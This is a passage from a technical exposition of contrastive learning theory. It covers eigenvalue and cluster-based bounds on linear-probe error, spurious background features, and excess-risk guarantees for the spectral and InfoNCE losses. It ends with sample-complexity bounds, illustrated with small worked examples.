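3. No term in this sum is negative. Drop the first k. In each of the others, 1 − γᵢ is at least 1 − γₖ₊₁. Divide by 2(1 − γₖ₊₁).

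Johnson and colleagues prove the identity in the second step, and HaoChen and colleagues prove an equivalent bound using the graph's Laplacian. For a 0/1 label, (g(x) − g(x⁺))² is 1 when the pair's labels differ and 0 otherwise, so the numerator is the label disagreement.

In the four-view example the eigenvalues are 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the label disagreement is 0.1. With k = 1 the bound is 0.1/(2 × 0.2) = 0.25. The true error is also 0.25, because the best prediction from a constant embedding is ½ for every view. With k = 2 the bound drops to 0.1/(2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.056, while the true error is 0, since the label is an exact combination of the constant and the class feature. The bound is still positive because it must hold for every function with a disagreement of 0.1, including one that varies only within a class.

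A squared error converts into a classification error. If the probe predicts class A whenever the approximation of g exceeds ½, it can be wrong only where the approximation is off by at least ½, which is a squared error of at least ¼. So

classification error ≤ 4 × (energy outside) ≤ 2 × (label disagreement) / (1 − γₖ₊₁).

The same final bound holds for any number of classes, with one 0/1 function per class. The corresponding constant in HaoChen and colleagues' proof is half as large because they count each disagreeing pair once, although it affects the functions of two classes. This slip does not change how the bound scales.

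Small label disagreement is a mild requirement. Johnson and colleagues show that if a function g predicts a label from a single view with mean squared error e, then the mean squared difference between its predictions for the two views in a positive pair is at most 2e, since two predictions close to the same answer must be close to each other. The two views can depend on each other in any way, as long as one view is usually enough to identify the label.

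### From eigenvalues to clusters

Nobody can compute γₖ₊₁ for natural photographs, so HaoChen and colleagues restate the bound in terms of clusters in the augmentation graph. They use three quantities:

- α is the error with which some classifier can recover a photograph's label from one random view of it.
- The conductance of a set of views is the probability that the partner of a view in the set lies outside it.
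- The sparsest j-way partition splits all views into j groups so that the highest conductance among the groups is as low as possible. That value is ρⱼ.

A small ρⱼ means that the graph can be split into j pieces with little edge weight between them. In the four-view example, splitting the views by class gives ρ₂ = 0.1. Any three-way split puts at least one view in a piece by itself, and that view's partner is a different view half the time, so ρ₃ is 0.5.

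Theorem 3.8 of HaoChen and colleagues states that if k is at least twice the number of classes, and the network can represent a minimiser of the population spectral loss, then

probe error ≤ Õ( α / ρ² ), with ρ = ρ_⌊k/2⌋,

where Õ hides constants and a factor of log k. The numerator comes from the label disagreement, which is at most 2α, because when a classifier assigns different labels to two views of one photograph, at least one label must be wrong.

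The denominator comes from Cheeger's inequality, which relates a graph's eigenvalues to how small the conductance of a cut can be. HaoChen and colleagues use a version by Louis and Makarychev for splits into many groups. If γₖ₊₁ is close to 1, the graph can be split into about k/2 groups, each with conductance at most of order √((1 − γₖ₊₁) log k). So if every such split has a group with conductance at least ρ, then 1 − γₖ₊₁ must be at least of order ρ²/log k. Substituting this into the eigenvalue bound gives the theorem. The ½ is for convenience, and any fixed fraction of k below 1 works with a larger constant.

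The square makes a real difference for long, thin clusters. Suppose 100 views form a ring, and a view's partner is itself half the time and each neighbour a quarter of the time. Cutting the ring into two halves gives each half a conductance of 0.01, but 1 − γ₂ is only about 0.001. If the two halves are the two classes, the label disagreement is 0.01. With k = 3, the eigenvalue bound on the squared error is then 1.27, which is useless because the label's total energy is only 0.5. The embedding is still useful, since the three leading eigenfunctions are a constant, a sine and a cosine around the ring, and a probe on them separates the two halves perfectly. A chain of French bulldogs, each slightly different from the next, could behave in the same way.

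The theorem can also be useless in much simpler cases. At k = 4, the smallest dimension it allows for two classes, the four-view example has ρ₂² = 0.01, while α must be at least 0.05. The ratio α/ρ₂² is therefore at least 5, even though two dimensions already classify perfectly. This happens because ρ₂ measures how well the two classes are separated, while the theorem needs a measure of how well each cluster is connected internally. So k must exceed twice the number of clusters, not just twice the number of classes. When it does, HaoChen and colleagues expect α to be far smaller than ρ².

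They prove this for one family of data. Each cluster is a Gaussian cloud passed through a smooth transformation that stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most κ. Augmentation adds slight noise of total size σ. In d dimensions, ρ is at least of order σ/(κ√d), while α falls faster, as a power of 1/d whose exponent grows with the separation between clusters. Two points in one cluster may lie farther apart than the centres of two clusters, so grouping points by distance would fail. The labels can also merge the clusters in any way, so an embedding that separates breeds can serve both a task about species and one about large and small dogs.

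Photographs may have a much larger α than this. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows four random crops of one dog photograph whose visible subjects are a dog, a ship, fog and a blanket. The eigenvalue bound, plus α for the views whose best-guess label is not the photograph's label, gives an error of at most 4α/(1 − γₖ₊₁) + α. For α = 0.01, the bound is 0.09 if γₖ₊₁ is 0.5, but more than 1 if γₖ₊₁ is 0.96.

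Augmentation affects both parts of that fraction. Stronger crops connect more photographs, which lowers γₖ₊₁, but they cut the subject out more often, which raises α. Chen, Chen and colleagues tried to lower α by simplifying the images with a truncated singular value decomposition before training. This reduced the labelling errors but weakened the connections in the graph, so it could help or hurt. They recommend combining it with weak augmentation, extra images from a generative model, and embeddings of 512 or 1,024 dimensions. With very weak augmentation, the eigenvalues stay so close to 1 that the bound guarantees nothing, so any good accuracy must come partly from the network.

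### The best features for an unknown task

The bounds so far show that the top eigenspace is good enough for certain labels. Johnson and colleagues show that no other set of k features does better in the worst case. Suppose we know only that the target g satisfies E[(g(x) − g(x⁺))²] ≤ ε. The worst-case error of a k-dimensional space of features is its error on the target it approximates worst. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the top eigenspace makes this error as small as possible, and the error is then exactly ε/(2(1 − γₖ₊₁)).

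Let F be any space of k features. The first k + 1 eigenfunctions span a space with one more dimension than F, so it contains a nonzero function h that is orthogonal to everything in F. By the identity above, the mean-square change in h across pairs is at most 2(1 − γₖ₊₁) times its energy. If we scale h so that this change equals ε, its energy is at least ε/(2(1 − γₖ₊₁)), and F captures none of it. By the bound already proved, the top eigenspace's error is never larger than this, so no space of k features has a smaller worst-case error.

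In the four-view example with k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound was exact because the worst target for the constant embedding is the class label, up to a constant shift. With k = 2, the worst target varies only within a class, and the class label is easier to fit than that target.

By the same theorem, the top eigenspace has the smallest worst-case change across pairs of any k-dimensional space. Every function in it with mean square 1 has a mean squared change of at most 2(1 − γₖ). When γₖ is close to 1, a probe on these features therefore cannot depend heavily on details that differ between two views of the same photograph.

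Johnson and colleagues note that the result assumes views have the same distribution in pretraining and in the downstream task, and that it covers only linear predictors. They also note that the top eigenspace is the best choice only when nothing else is known about the target. The worst case includes functions of any size, so if more than k eigenvalues equal 1, the worst error is infinite for every choice of features. This is because a function that is constant on each disconnected part of the graph never changes within a pair, however large its values are. Real labels are 0 or 1, so their error cannot grow in this way. A larger k lowers γₖ₊₁ and the worst error, but learning the probe then requires more labelled examples.

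### Tasks that the pairs work against

The theory does not guarantee low error on labels that often differ within a positive pair. In the four-view example, one such task is separating A1 and B1 from A2 and B2, which is like telling faces from bodies among the dogs and cats. The two views in a pair disagree on this label 45% of the time, so with k = 2 the bound is 0.45/(2 × 0.9) = 0.25, which is also the true error.

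If augmentation changes colours at random, the colour of one view is a poor predictor of the colour of its partner, so any function of colour has a small eigenvalue. A probe that separates ripe from unripe tomatoes would then do poorly. Functions of an object's position in the frame also have small eigenvalues when the views are random crops. If augmentation removes colour altogether, for example by turning every view grey, no function of a view can recover it, and α itself is large for the tomato task.

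*Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that a contrastive network learned shape features similar to those of a network trained with labels, but the supervised network learned many more colour features. The paper also explains why people accept this loss of colour features. With cropping as the only augmentation, the contrastive network learned some meaningful features but also kept a dense mixture of colour features, which agrees with the SimCLR results on colour distortion. In spectral terms, colour that survives augmentation has a large eigenvalue and takes up leading dimensions that object features could have used.

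The objection is therefore correct, but it applies to any method that compresses views into k numbers before the task is known. Whenever there are more than k possible views, some function of them is orthogonal to all k features. The choice of augmentations determines which functions are lost, so if colour is known to matter, the augmentations should leave it unchanged. Keeping more dimensions can also help, since a feature with a small but positive eigenvalue is included once k is large enough.

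Rare classes can also fall outside the top eigenspace with little effect on the average error rate. Suppose that a class makes up 1% of all views and that half of its views' partners belong to other classes. The label disagreement is then only 0.01, but the label's variance is about the same, 0.0099. An embedding could therefore drop the class entirely and still satisfy the bound, and a probe that never predicts the class would be 99% accurate.

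### When the leading features are the wrong ones

A feature can be stable across pairs and still be irrelevant to the task. For example, a dataset might contain photographs of landbirds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds, with all four combinations equally common. A crop or distortion often obscures the bird but seldom the background. Suppose that a view's partner shares both bird type and background with probability 0.70, only the background with probability 0.20, only the bird type with probability 0.06, and neither with probability 0.04. The background feature then has eigenvalue 0.70 + 0.20 − 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.80, and the bird feature has 0.70 + 0.06 − 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.52.

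With k = 2, the spectral loss keeps only the constant and the background, so a probe could not recognise the birds however many labels it had. With k = 3, the embedding contains both the background and the bird, but the background has the larger scale. Let a = ±1 stand for the background and y = ±1 for the bird. If every labelled landbird is on land and every labelled waterbird is on water, the probe with the widest margin between the classes has the score 0.80a + 0.52y. For a waterbird on land, the terms have opposite signs and the background term is larger, so the probe gets every such bird wrong. Labelled examples of all four combinations of bird and background would fix this, because the bird coordinate alone separates the classes.

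Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, analyse a four-group graph of this kind and conclude that equally sized groups in pretraining do not stop a downstream classifier from relying on the irrelevant feature. To look for the pattern in real data, they trained a classifier to tell each pair of groups apart and used its errors on augmented images as a proxy for how often augmentation moves an image from one group to the other. On all four datasets they measured, augmentation confused two classes that share an irrelevant attribute more often than it confused two attributes within a class. The measure is indirect, since small birds may be harder to classify than large backgrounds, but that difficulty would probably affect contrastive training too.

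Rebalancing the groups before pretraining did not reliably help, which fits the bird example, where the groups are already balanced. Hamidieh and colleagues instead change the positive pairs by pruning the last layers of the encoder to create an altered version of each embedding. They then train the network to ignore the difference. This improved accuracy on the worst-served group without group labels in pretraining.

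Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, treat early reliance on a few dominant singular directions of the learned features as a warning sign. They address the same problem by adding a penalty that pushes the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix towards equality. The penalty improved robustness and transfer to new tasks for both SimCLR and SimSiam.

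The bird example suggests that the theory can explain only part of this. If both features have mean square 1, the probe's score becomes a + y, which is zero for a waterbird on land, so the probe no longer follows the background but still does not identify the bird. Equalising the scales also does not help at k = 2, where the embedding lacks the bird feature. Larger gains would require the network to learn different features during training, and a theory of the loss's minimisers does not describe training.

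## How does a small excess loss turn into a downstream guarantee?

The guarantees so far apply only to embeddings that minimize the loss, but a trained network's population loss is slightly above the minimum. The difference is called the excess contrastive risk. For the spectral loss, a short argument bounds a linear classifier's error in terms of this excess. For InfoNCE, the best-developed results concern ranking.

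### A linear head for the spectral loss

For the spectral loss, the excess contrastive risk is the mean squared error of the score as an estimate of the density ratio, E[(s − r)²] over independent pairs. Let g(x) be 1 if view x belongs to class A and 0 otherwise. Averaging the embeddings of all views, weighted by their labels, gives a weight vector

w = E[g(x') f(x')].

This is the mean embedding of class A times the frequency of the class. When classes are equally common, it makes the same predictions as the averages-based classifier of Arora and colleagues. Its output for a view x is

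f(x)ᵀw = E[s(x,x') g(x')],

where x' is an independent draw. If s equalled r, this average would be E[g(x⁺) | x], the probability that the partner of x belongs to class A. The actual output differs from that probability by the average of (s − r)g. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of this average is at most the average of (s − r)² times the average of g². Averaging over x gives

E[( f(x)ᵀw − E[g(x⁺) | x] )²] ≤ excess × E[g²] ≤ excess,

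since E[g²] is the frequency of class A.

The head therefore predicts the partner's label, and the label disagreement limits how far that is from the label of x itself. By Jensen's inequality, the mean squared difference between E[g(x⁺) | x] and g(x) is at most E[(g(x⁺) − g(x))²], which is the label disagreement. Root mean squared errors add at worst, so

E[( f(x)ᵀw − g(x) )²] ≤ ( √excess + √disagreement )².

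In the four-view example with k = 2, the excess is 0.02 and the disagreement is 0.1, so the bound on squared error is (0.141 + 0.316)² ≈ 0.21. The head outputs 0.9 for A views and 0.1 for B views, a squared error of 0.01. Predicting class A whenever the output exceeds ½ makes no mistakes. Multiplying the bound by four to convert it to classification error gives 84%, which is worse than guessing.

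The same argument covers regression. For a numerical target g, the mean squared difference in g within a pair replaces the label disagreement, and the factor E[g²] stays.

### Why the bound is loose

The Cauchy-Schwarz step treats all errors in the scores as if they were aligned with the label. In the example, the score is 0.2 too low for a view paired with itself and 0.2 too high for the other view of its class. These errors cancel when averaged over the class, so the head predicts the partner's label exactly. Jensen's inequality loses a further factor of ten, because it gives a bound of 0.1 when the true value is 0.01.

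Two small changes reduce the bound from 0.21 to 0.10 without any new assumptions. First, E[g²] is ½ here, so ½ can replace the 1 in the bound. Second, because T has no negative eigenvalues, the mean squared difference between E[g(x⁺) | x] and g(x) is at most half the disagreement.

A better choice of weights helps more. Replace g in the formula for w with any other function u. The same argument shows that the head's output is close to Tu, with a mean squared error of at most excess × E[u²]. Now choose u so that Tu = g, which means dividing each coefficient cᵢ of the label by its eigenvalue γᵢ. The disagreement term disappears:

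E[( f(x)ᵀw − g(x) )²] ≤ excess × (c₁²/γ₁² + c₂²/γ₂² + …).

In the example, the label has coefficients ½ and ½ on features with eigenvalues 1 and 0.8. The sum is 0.64 and the bound is 0.013. The error goes to zero as the excess loss does, so at zero excess a linear head recovers such a label completely.

The bound is large for labels that often change within a pair. For the task that separates A1 and B1 from A2 and B2, half of the label's energy lies on features with eigenvalue 0.1, so the sum is 25.25 and the bound is 0.51, about twice the error of always predicting ½.

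### Many weak features

A larger version of the example shows a more serious problem, which is that the excess can be large even when the embedding separates the classes perfectly. Suppose each class has N equally likely views. A view's partner is the view itself with probability 0.1, a random view of the same class with probability 0.8, and a random view of the other class with probability 0.1. With N = 2 this is the four-view example. For any N, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.8 and 2(N − 1) copies of 0.1. The best two-dimensional embedding separates the classes perfectly, but it discards the 2(N − 1) features with eigenvalue 0.1, and each adds 0.01 to the excess.

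| Best embedding with k = 2 | 2 views per class | 1,000 views per class |
|---|---|---|
| Excess contrastive risk | 0.02 | 20 |
| First bound | 0.21 | 23 |
| First bound with both repairs | 0.10 | 11 |
| Bound with reweighted labels | 0.013 | 13 |
| Eigenvalue bound for the best probe | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| True error of the label-weighted head | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A predictor that always outputs ½ has an error of 0.25, so the first three bounds give no useful guarantee in the last column. The eigenvalue bound, disagreement/(2(1 − γₖ₊₁)), doesn't change, but it applies only to an exact minimiser.

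It extends to near-minimisers if the loss is compared with the best k-dimensional loss instead of the unrestricted minimum. Let η be the network's loss minus −(γ₁² + … + γ_k²). Let bᵢ be the share of eigenfunction φᵢ's mean square that a linear combination of the network's outputs can reproduce. These shares add up to at most k. A score built from those outputs can lower the loss by at most the sum of all γᵢ²bᵢ, so whatever part of the top k features is missing, features with eigenvalues of at most γₖ₊₁ must replace it. Hence

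(1 − b₁) + … + (1 − b_k) ≤ η / (γ_k² − γₖ₊₁²).

In the example, the denominator is 0.64 − 0.01 = 0.63 for every N. If a network's loss is 0.04 above the best two-dimensional loss, its outputs miss at most 0.063 of the two leading features, and the best probe's squared error on the class label is at most half of that, about 0.03. If a label also has energy outside the top k features, that energy adds to the error.

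The bound gives no guarantee when γₖ equals γₖ₊₁, and with such a tie a low loss may not help downstream classification at all. In *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) construct positive pairs for which an encoder gives both members of each pair the same embedding and spreads its embeddings evenly over the sphere, yet classifies no better than chance.

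### InfoNCE and a weighted vote

For InfoNCE, the excess contrastive risk is τ times the average KL divergence between the true distribution of an anchor's partners, p(x'|x), and the distribution q(x'|x) that the scores define. The first step towards a guarantee is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any event by √(KL/2).

Take the event that the partner belongs to class A. The model's probability for it is a weighted vote, in which every labelled view x' votes for its own class with a weight proportional to exp(s(x,x')/τ). Squaring Pinsker's inequality and averaging over anchors shows that the vote predicts the partner's label with a mean squared error of at most excess/(2τ). Adding the difference between the partner's label and the view's own label gives

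mean squared error ≤ ( √(excess/2τ) + √(disagreement/2) )².

This classifier resembles a nearest-neighbour vote more than a linear probe, because it uses exponentials of the scores.

In the four-view example, the best one-dimensional InfoNCE score separates only the classes and has an excess loss of 0.0056τ. This gives a bound of 0.076, while the vote's true error is again 0.01. With 1,000 views per class, a score that separates only the classes has an excess loss of about 0.38τ, and the bound rises to 0.44. This bound is also useless, but it grows far more slowly than the spectral bounds because InfoNCE penalises the logarithm of a large density ratio, while the spectral loss penalises its square.

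### Ranking accuracy

Retrieval needs no labels, and here the link to InfoNCE is most direct. In their paper on statistical consistency, Li and colleagues study ranking accuracy, the chance that an anchor's partner outranks a random negative. No score can do better than one that ranks candidates by density ratio. Ryu and colleagues had already shown that exact minimisers of InfoNCE rank in this optimal way. Li and colleagues' inequality, published in May 2026, covers every score:

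(best ranking accuracy) − (ranking accuracy of s) ≤ √( (2/τ) × excess ).

The proof has four steps.

1. Subtract a number from all of an anchor's scores so that exp(s/τ) averages 1 over independent draws. This changes neither the loss nor the ranking, and it makes exp(s/τ) the model's estimate of the density ratio.
2. Take two candidates that the score puts in the wrong order. The ranking accuracy lost on them is proportional to the difference between their true density ratios.
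3. To put them in the wrong order, the model's two estimates must together be off by at least that difference. The total loss in ranking accuracy is therefore at most the average absolute error of the estimated ratio.
4. That average error is the total absolute difference between p(x'|x) and q(x'|x), which Pinsker's inequality bounds by √(2KL).

The factor 1/τ cancels a factor of τ in Li and colleagues' loss, so it isn't a penalty for low temperatures. The excess divided by τ is the average KL divergence. Most code computes InfoNCE without the factor of τ, and the bound is then √(2 × excess).

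In the four-view example, the best possible ranking accuracy is 0.7125, because partners sometimes come from the other class and a random negative is sometimes the anchor's own partner. The class-only score reaches 0.70, so its true shortfall is 0.0125, while the inequality's upper bound is 0.106. With 1,000 views per class, the true shortfall is 0.025 and the bound is 0.87, which is larger than the 0.5 gap between a perfect ranking and a random one.

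For the bound to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, the average KL divergence must be at most 0.005. With a million candidates, even a shortfall of 0.001 means that on average about 1,000 more items rank above the partner than under the best ranking. The inequality shows that the ranking approaches the best possible one as the excess shrinks, but not that the partner comes first.

### A faster rate when near-ties are rare

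The square root is pessimistic when most candidates have clearly different density ratios. In their October 2026 paper on approximation, Li and colleagues assume that, for two independent candidates x' and x'' and every t > 0,

P( |r(x,x') − r(x,x'')| ≤ t ) ≤ C t^μ.

Near-ties are rarer when μ is larger. If the density ratio is also bounded, the shortfall in ranking accuracy is at most a constant times excess^((μ+1)/(μ+2)). With μ = 0 this is the square root again, and the exponent approaches 1 as μ grows. Ignoring constants, an excess of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.01 for μ = 0, about 0.002 for μ = 1 and 0.001 for μ = 2.

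The exponent comes from balancing two contributions to the downstream loss. Misordered candidates whose ratios differ by less than t contribute at most t each and have probability at most C t^μ, so together they contribute at most C t^(μ+1). When the ratios differ by more, each contribution is at most the squared difference divided by t. Because the ratio is bounded, the excess loss bounds the squared errors up to a constant factor, so these candidates together contribute at most a multiple of excess/t. Setting t = excess^(1/(μ+2)) balances the two contributions.

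As stated, the condition also counts exact ties, which cannot reduce ranking accuracy. With augmented images, most pairs of views never occur together, so two random candidates usually both have a density ratio of 0, and the condition holds only with μ = 0. Counting only differences strictly between 0 and t would fix this, and the trade-off argument would still hold. In the four-view example, no nonzero difference is below 0.4, so the shortfall would then be proportional to the excess.

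### What the embedding keeps

Lin and Mei ask how much an embedding reveals about the partner. In statistics, a summary of the data is sufficient if it is as informative as the data themselves. An embedding f(x) is sufficient in this sense if it predicts the partner x⁺ as well as x does. Lin and Mei measure how far an embedding falls short in three ways and prove that the three agree:

- the mutual information between x and x⁺ minus that between f(x) and x⁺;
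- the lowest loss of any score that depends on x only through f(x), minus the lowest loss of any score at all;
- the average KL divergence between the distribution of partners given x and the distribution given f(x).

The second form implies that the information lost is at most excess/τ, because the trained score depends on x only through f(x). The same definitions work for the other losses in the f-divergence family, including the chi-squared loss.

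Their regression theorem concerns a numerical property h\*(x̄) of the original photograph x̄, such as a person's age. It states that some function h of the embedding satisfies

E[( h(f(x)) − h\*(x̄) )²] ≤ c ( B² √(information lost) + augmentation error )

where c is a constant and B bounds the size of the target. The augmentation error is the mean squared change in the target when augmentation turns the photograph into a view. The error of the best prediction of the target from one view can take its place, and this is never larger. The theorem also covers embeddings of unaugmented photographs, but only if photographs and views have the same distribution, which is not true of colour-distorted crops.

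For squared error, we can avoid the square root. Replacing x with f(x) changes the expected target on the partner, and by Pinsker's inequality the mean square of that change is at most 2B² times the information lost. The first term can therefore be proportional to the information lost, as in the linear guarantee for the spectral loss.

The function h may be far from linear. Suppose an encoder maps A1, B1, A2 and B2 to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. This encoder loses no information, but a linear classifier on that number gets at most three of the four views right. Lin and Mei's result for linear heads assumes that the encoder is linear and that the part of the input it discards averages to zero, given the part it keeps. Standard normal inputs meet the second condition, for example.

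The classification theorem bounds the KL divergence between the true class probabilities and the predicted ones. It requires every class to have probability at least e^(−B) for every view, and the bound grows with B. For a clear photograph of a dog, the probability of "cat" is near zero, so B would have to be very large. For labels this certain, applying the regression theorem to 0/1 labels is more useful.

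### Similarity search on new data

Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, considers a search that picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the candidate's score and τ is the temperature. As τ approaches 0, this becomes an ordinary search for the highest score. He compares the random search with an ideal one, which picks candidates with probability proportional to their true density ratios with the query. These ratios depend on how positive pairs are defined, so that definition determines which candidates count as similar.

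Whiteley proves that, up to a constant log m, the population InfoNCE loss with m negatives is close to the expected cross-entropy between the two searches over m new candidates. Cross-entropy is the log loss of one distribution when the other generates the data. The two quantities differ by at most

4E[r²]/(τm) + log(1 + e^(2/τ)/m),

where E[r²] is one plus the chi-squared divergence. At τ = 0.5, with SimCLR's 16,382 negatives, the second term is 0.003. At τ = 0.1 it is about 10, so the bound says nothing. Leaving the positive pair out of the denominator, a variant known as decoupled contrastive learning, removes the second term.

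This result is about the probabilities of the search results, while ranking accuracy depends only on their order. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves every ranking unchanged but changes the softmax probabilities, and usually the loss. An encoder can therefore rank well even when its search probabilities are poor. Even a perfect encoder has nonzero cross-entropy, because cross-entropy includes the unavoidable randomness of the ideal search.

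### Bounds on the supervised loss

Another line of work compares the contrastive loss directly with a supervised loss, usually the cross-entropy of the averages-based classifier, or mean classifier. The difference between the two is the surrogate gap. InfoNCE sums over m negatives and the supervised loss sums over K classes, so Zhang and colleagues replace both sums with averages to make the losses comparable.

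Li and colleagues discuss several such results, including *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses* by Bao, Nagano and Nozawa (2022). By these bounds, a small contrastive loss implies a small supervised loss for a linear classifier. Li and colleagues object that the bounds do not establish consistency, meaning that the downstream result approaches the best achievable one as the excess contrastive loss goes to zero. In the four-view example with k = 1 and τ = 1, the best InfoNCE embedding has zero excess loss, but the mean classifier has only 90% confidence in the right class, a cross-entropy of 0.105. Larger weights on the same embedding would bring the cross-entropy as close to zero as desired.

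The results above also differ in what remains when the excess reaches zero:

| Result | Downstream task | Predictor | What remains at zero excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral loss, label-weighted head | regression, classification | linear | label disagreement |
| Spectral loss, reweighted labels | regression, classification | linear | nothing, if Tu = g has a solution |
| InfoNCE, weighted vote | classification | softmax vote | label disagreement |
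| Li and colleagues | retrieval | the scores | nothing |
| Lin and Mei | regression, classification | any function of the embedding | augmentation error |
| Whiteley | softmax search | the scores | terms of order 1/m |
| Surrogate-gap bounds | classification | class means | the minimum contrastive loss and the gap |

Consistency for retrieval does not imply consistency for classification. Li and colleagues' theorem is about ranking partners, and a model can rank partners perfectly even when the two items in a pair often belong to different classes.

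Many surrogate-gap bounds assume that partners are independent given the class. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* replaces that assumption with a measurable term, the discrepancy, which is the average distance between the mean embedding of a view's partners and the mean embedding of its class. It bounds the supervised loss, roughly, by the contrastive loss plus the discrepancy plus a generalisation error. The discrepancy is zero under the independence assumption, and it is always at most the average distance between partners plus the average spread of a class around its mean. Measuring it requires labels. A good embedding can still have a positive discrepancy. For example, the two-dimensional spectral embedding of the four-view example separates the classes perfectly, but its discrepancy is 0.18 because a tenth of each view's partners come from the other class.

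## How many pairs and negatives do the guarantees need?

The guarantees so far concern the population loss, which nobody can compute. Training lowers an average over n positive pairs and a limited number of negatives. Let F be the set of networks that training can choose from, f̂ the one with the lowest training loss, and L* the lowest population loss of any score. The excess contrastive risk then splits in two:

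L(f̂) − L* = [ L(f̂) − min over F of L ] + [ min over F of L − L* ].

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from finite data. The second is the approximation error, which remains even with infinite data because the networks in F, or their k dimensions, cannot express the ideal score. In the earlier example with 1,000 views per class, the excess of 20 is all approximation error.

Suppose the training loss and the population loss differ by at most ε for every network in F. The network f̂ has a training loss no higher than that of the best network in F, so its population loss is at most 2ε above the best. This bounds the estimation error, and the hard part is finding ε.

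### Unlabelled and labelled data for the spectral loss

HaoChen and colleagues measure the flexibility of F by its Rademacher complexity, Rad(n), which is how closely the networks' outputs can follow n random plus and minus signs. For a typical family of networks it is about √(R/n), where R grows with the size of the family. To keep the constants readable, assume that every embedding coordinate lies between −1 and 1. Theorem 4.1 of HaoChen and colleagues then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

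L(f̂) − L(f*) ≲ k² ( Rad(n/2) + √(log(2/δ)/n) + δ )

where f* is a population minimiser, which they assume F contains, and ≲ hides a constant. Reaching an excess of ε takes about k⁴R/ε² photographs.

Theorem 4.2 carries this over to the linear probe:

probe error ≲ α log k / ρ² + (k³/Δ²) ( Rad(n/2) + √(log(2/δ)/n) + δ ), with Δ = γ_⌊3k/4⌋ − γ_k.

The first term is the population guarantee from before. The second is the error from having finite unlabelled data. It contains the eigenvalue gap Δ because a network with a slightly higher loss can replace one feature with another of nearly the same eigenvalue. Reducing this term to ε requires n to be about k⁶R/(ε²Δ⁴), so halving the gap multiplies the data requirement by 16. HaoChen and colleagues suggest that Δ is at least about ρ² and give a requirement proportional to 1/ρ⁴, but substituting ρ² for Δ gives 1/ρ⁸.

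The gap can also be zero when the network still learns the features the label needs. With two classes the theorem requires k ≥ 10. In the example with 1,000 views per class, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.8 and then a long run of 0.1, so γ₇ − γ₁₀ = 0 and the bound is infinite. But applying the previous section's argument to one feature at a time shows that a network whose loss is η above the best k-dimensional loss misses at most η/(γᵢ² − γ²ₖ₊₁) of feature i, which is η/0.63 for the class feature. The useful gap is therefore between the eigenvalues of the features the label needs and the first discarded eigenvalue, and ties among the smaller eigenvalues don't matter.

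Theorem 4.3 adds the cost of training the probe on n_lab labelled examples with r classes:

r C √(k/n_lab) + √(log(1/δ)/n_lab), with C ≥ 2(k+1)/γ_k.

C limits the size of the probe's weights. It contains 1/γ_k because features with small eigenvalues are small in the embedding and need large weights. R is absent from these terms, so the number of labels needed depends on the embedding dimension and not on the size of the network, which formalizes the claim that pretraining saves labels.

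The paper's introduction states that the number of labels needs to grow only linearly with k. But C also grows with k, so the theorem as stated requires a number of labels proportional to r²k³/γ_k². For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, k must be at least 4,002. Even with γ_k = 1 and a hidden constant of 1, bringing the first labelled term down to 0.1 takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ labels, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images. The theorem shows that the number of labels required is polynomial, but it can't be used to predict how many a real probe needs.

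### Why the sampled graph is not enough

An augmentation graph built from the dataset has almost no edges between photographs, so computing its eigenvectors directly is not a good alternative. HaoChen and colleagues add that collecting more data would not fix this, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

Suppose photographs are random points in a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and augmentation links two points if they differ by less than 0.1 in every coordinate. Two random points are linked with probability 0.19²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A million photographs form 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the expected number of links is 0.002. The dataset would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ photographs for each to have one neighbour on average, and each extra dimension multiplies that number by about five.

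A parametric network avoids this problem because the proof compares two averages of the loss rather than the two graphs, and the averages need to agree only for the networks in F. A table with a separate row for each view could follow any pattern of signs, so its Rademacher complexity would stay at 1 for every n and the bound would never improve. Linear functions on the cube whose weight vector has length at most 1 have a complexity of at most √(20/n), which is 0.0045 for a million photographs. The proof also relies on the assumption about f*, so F must be small enough to generalise and still contain a network that expresses the leading eigenfunctions.

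### Early bounds and the number of negatives

The spectral results have no parameter m for the number of negatives per anchor, because the training loss compares every photograph with every other. For InfoNCE and similar losses, the number of negatives is a separate choice. SimCLR and CLIP both used thousands per anchor, and practitioners generally found that more negatives helped, although the first theory suggested that more could hurt.

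Arora and colleagues use n training examples, each a tuple containing an anchor, its partner and m negatives. Their bound on the estimation error grows like m√k/√n. One factor of √m comes from how they bound the sensitivity of the loss, and the other from a complexity term that adds up the embeddings of all m negatives. MoCo, an image system, used 65,536 negatives, and with that many the bound is useful only if n is at least 65,536² × k, or about 550 billion tuples for k = 128.

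Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning*, removed almost all of this dependence. If every score difference in a tuple changes by at most t, the logistic loss changes by at most t, however many negatives there are, because its sensitivities to the separate negatives are softmax probabilities that add up to less than 1. It is therefore enough to approximate each score difference well, and the nm differences add only logarithmic factors. The error becomes √k/√n up to logarithms, and k/n if the training loss is close to zero. The paper also analyzes the network's k outputs together, whereas HaoChen and colleagues bound them one at a time. Lei and colleagues expect the joint analysis to replace a factor of k in the spectral bound with √k. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) extends the approach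 to deep networks with a milder dependence on the weights, and also gives a parameter-counting bound that does not depend on m.

Even so, none of these bounds improves as m grows. They compare the training loss with its expected value at the same m, so they don't measure how poorly a loss with few negatives approximates the loss with all of them.

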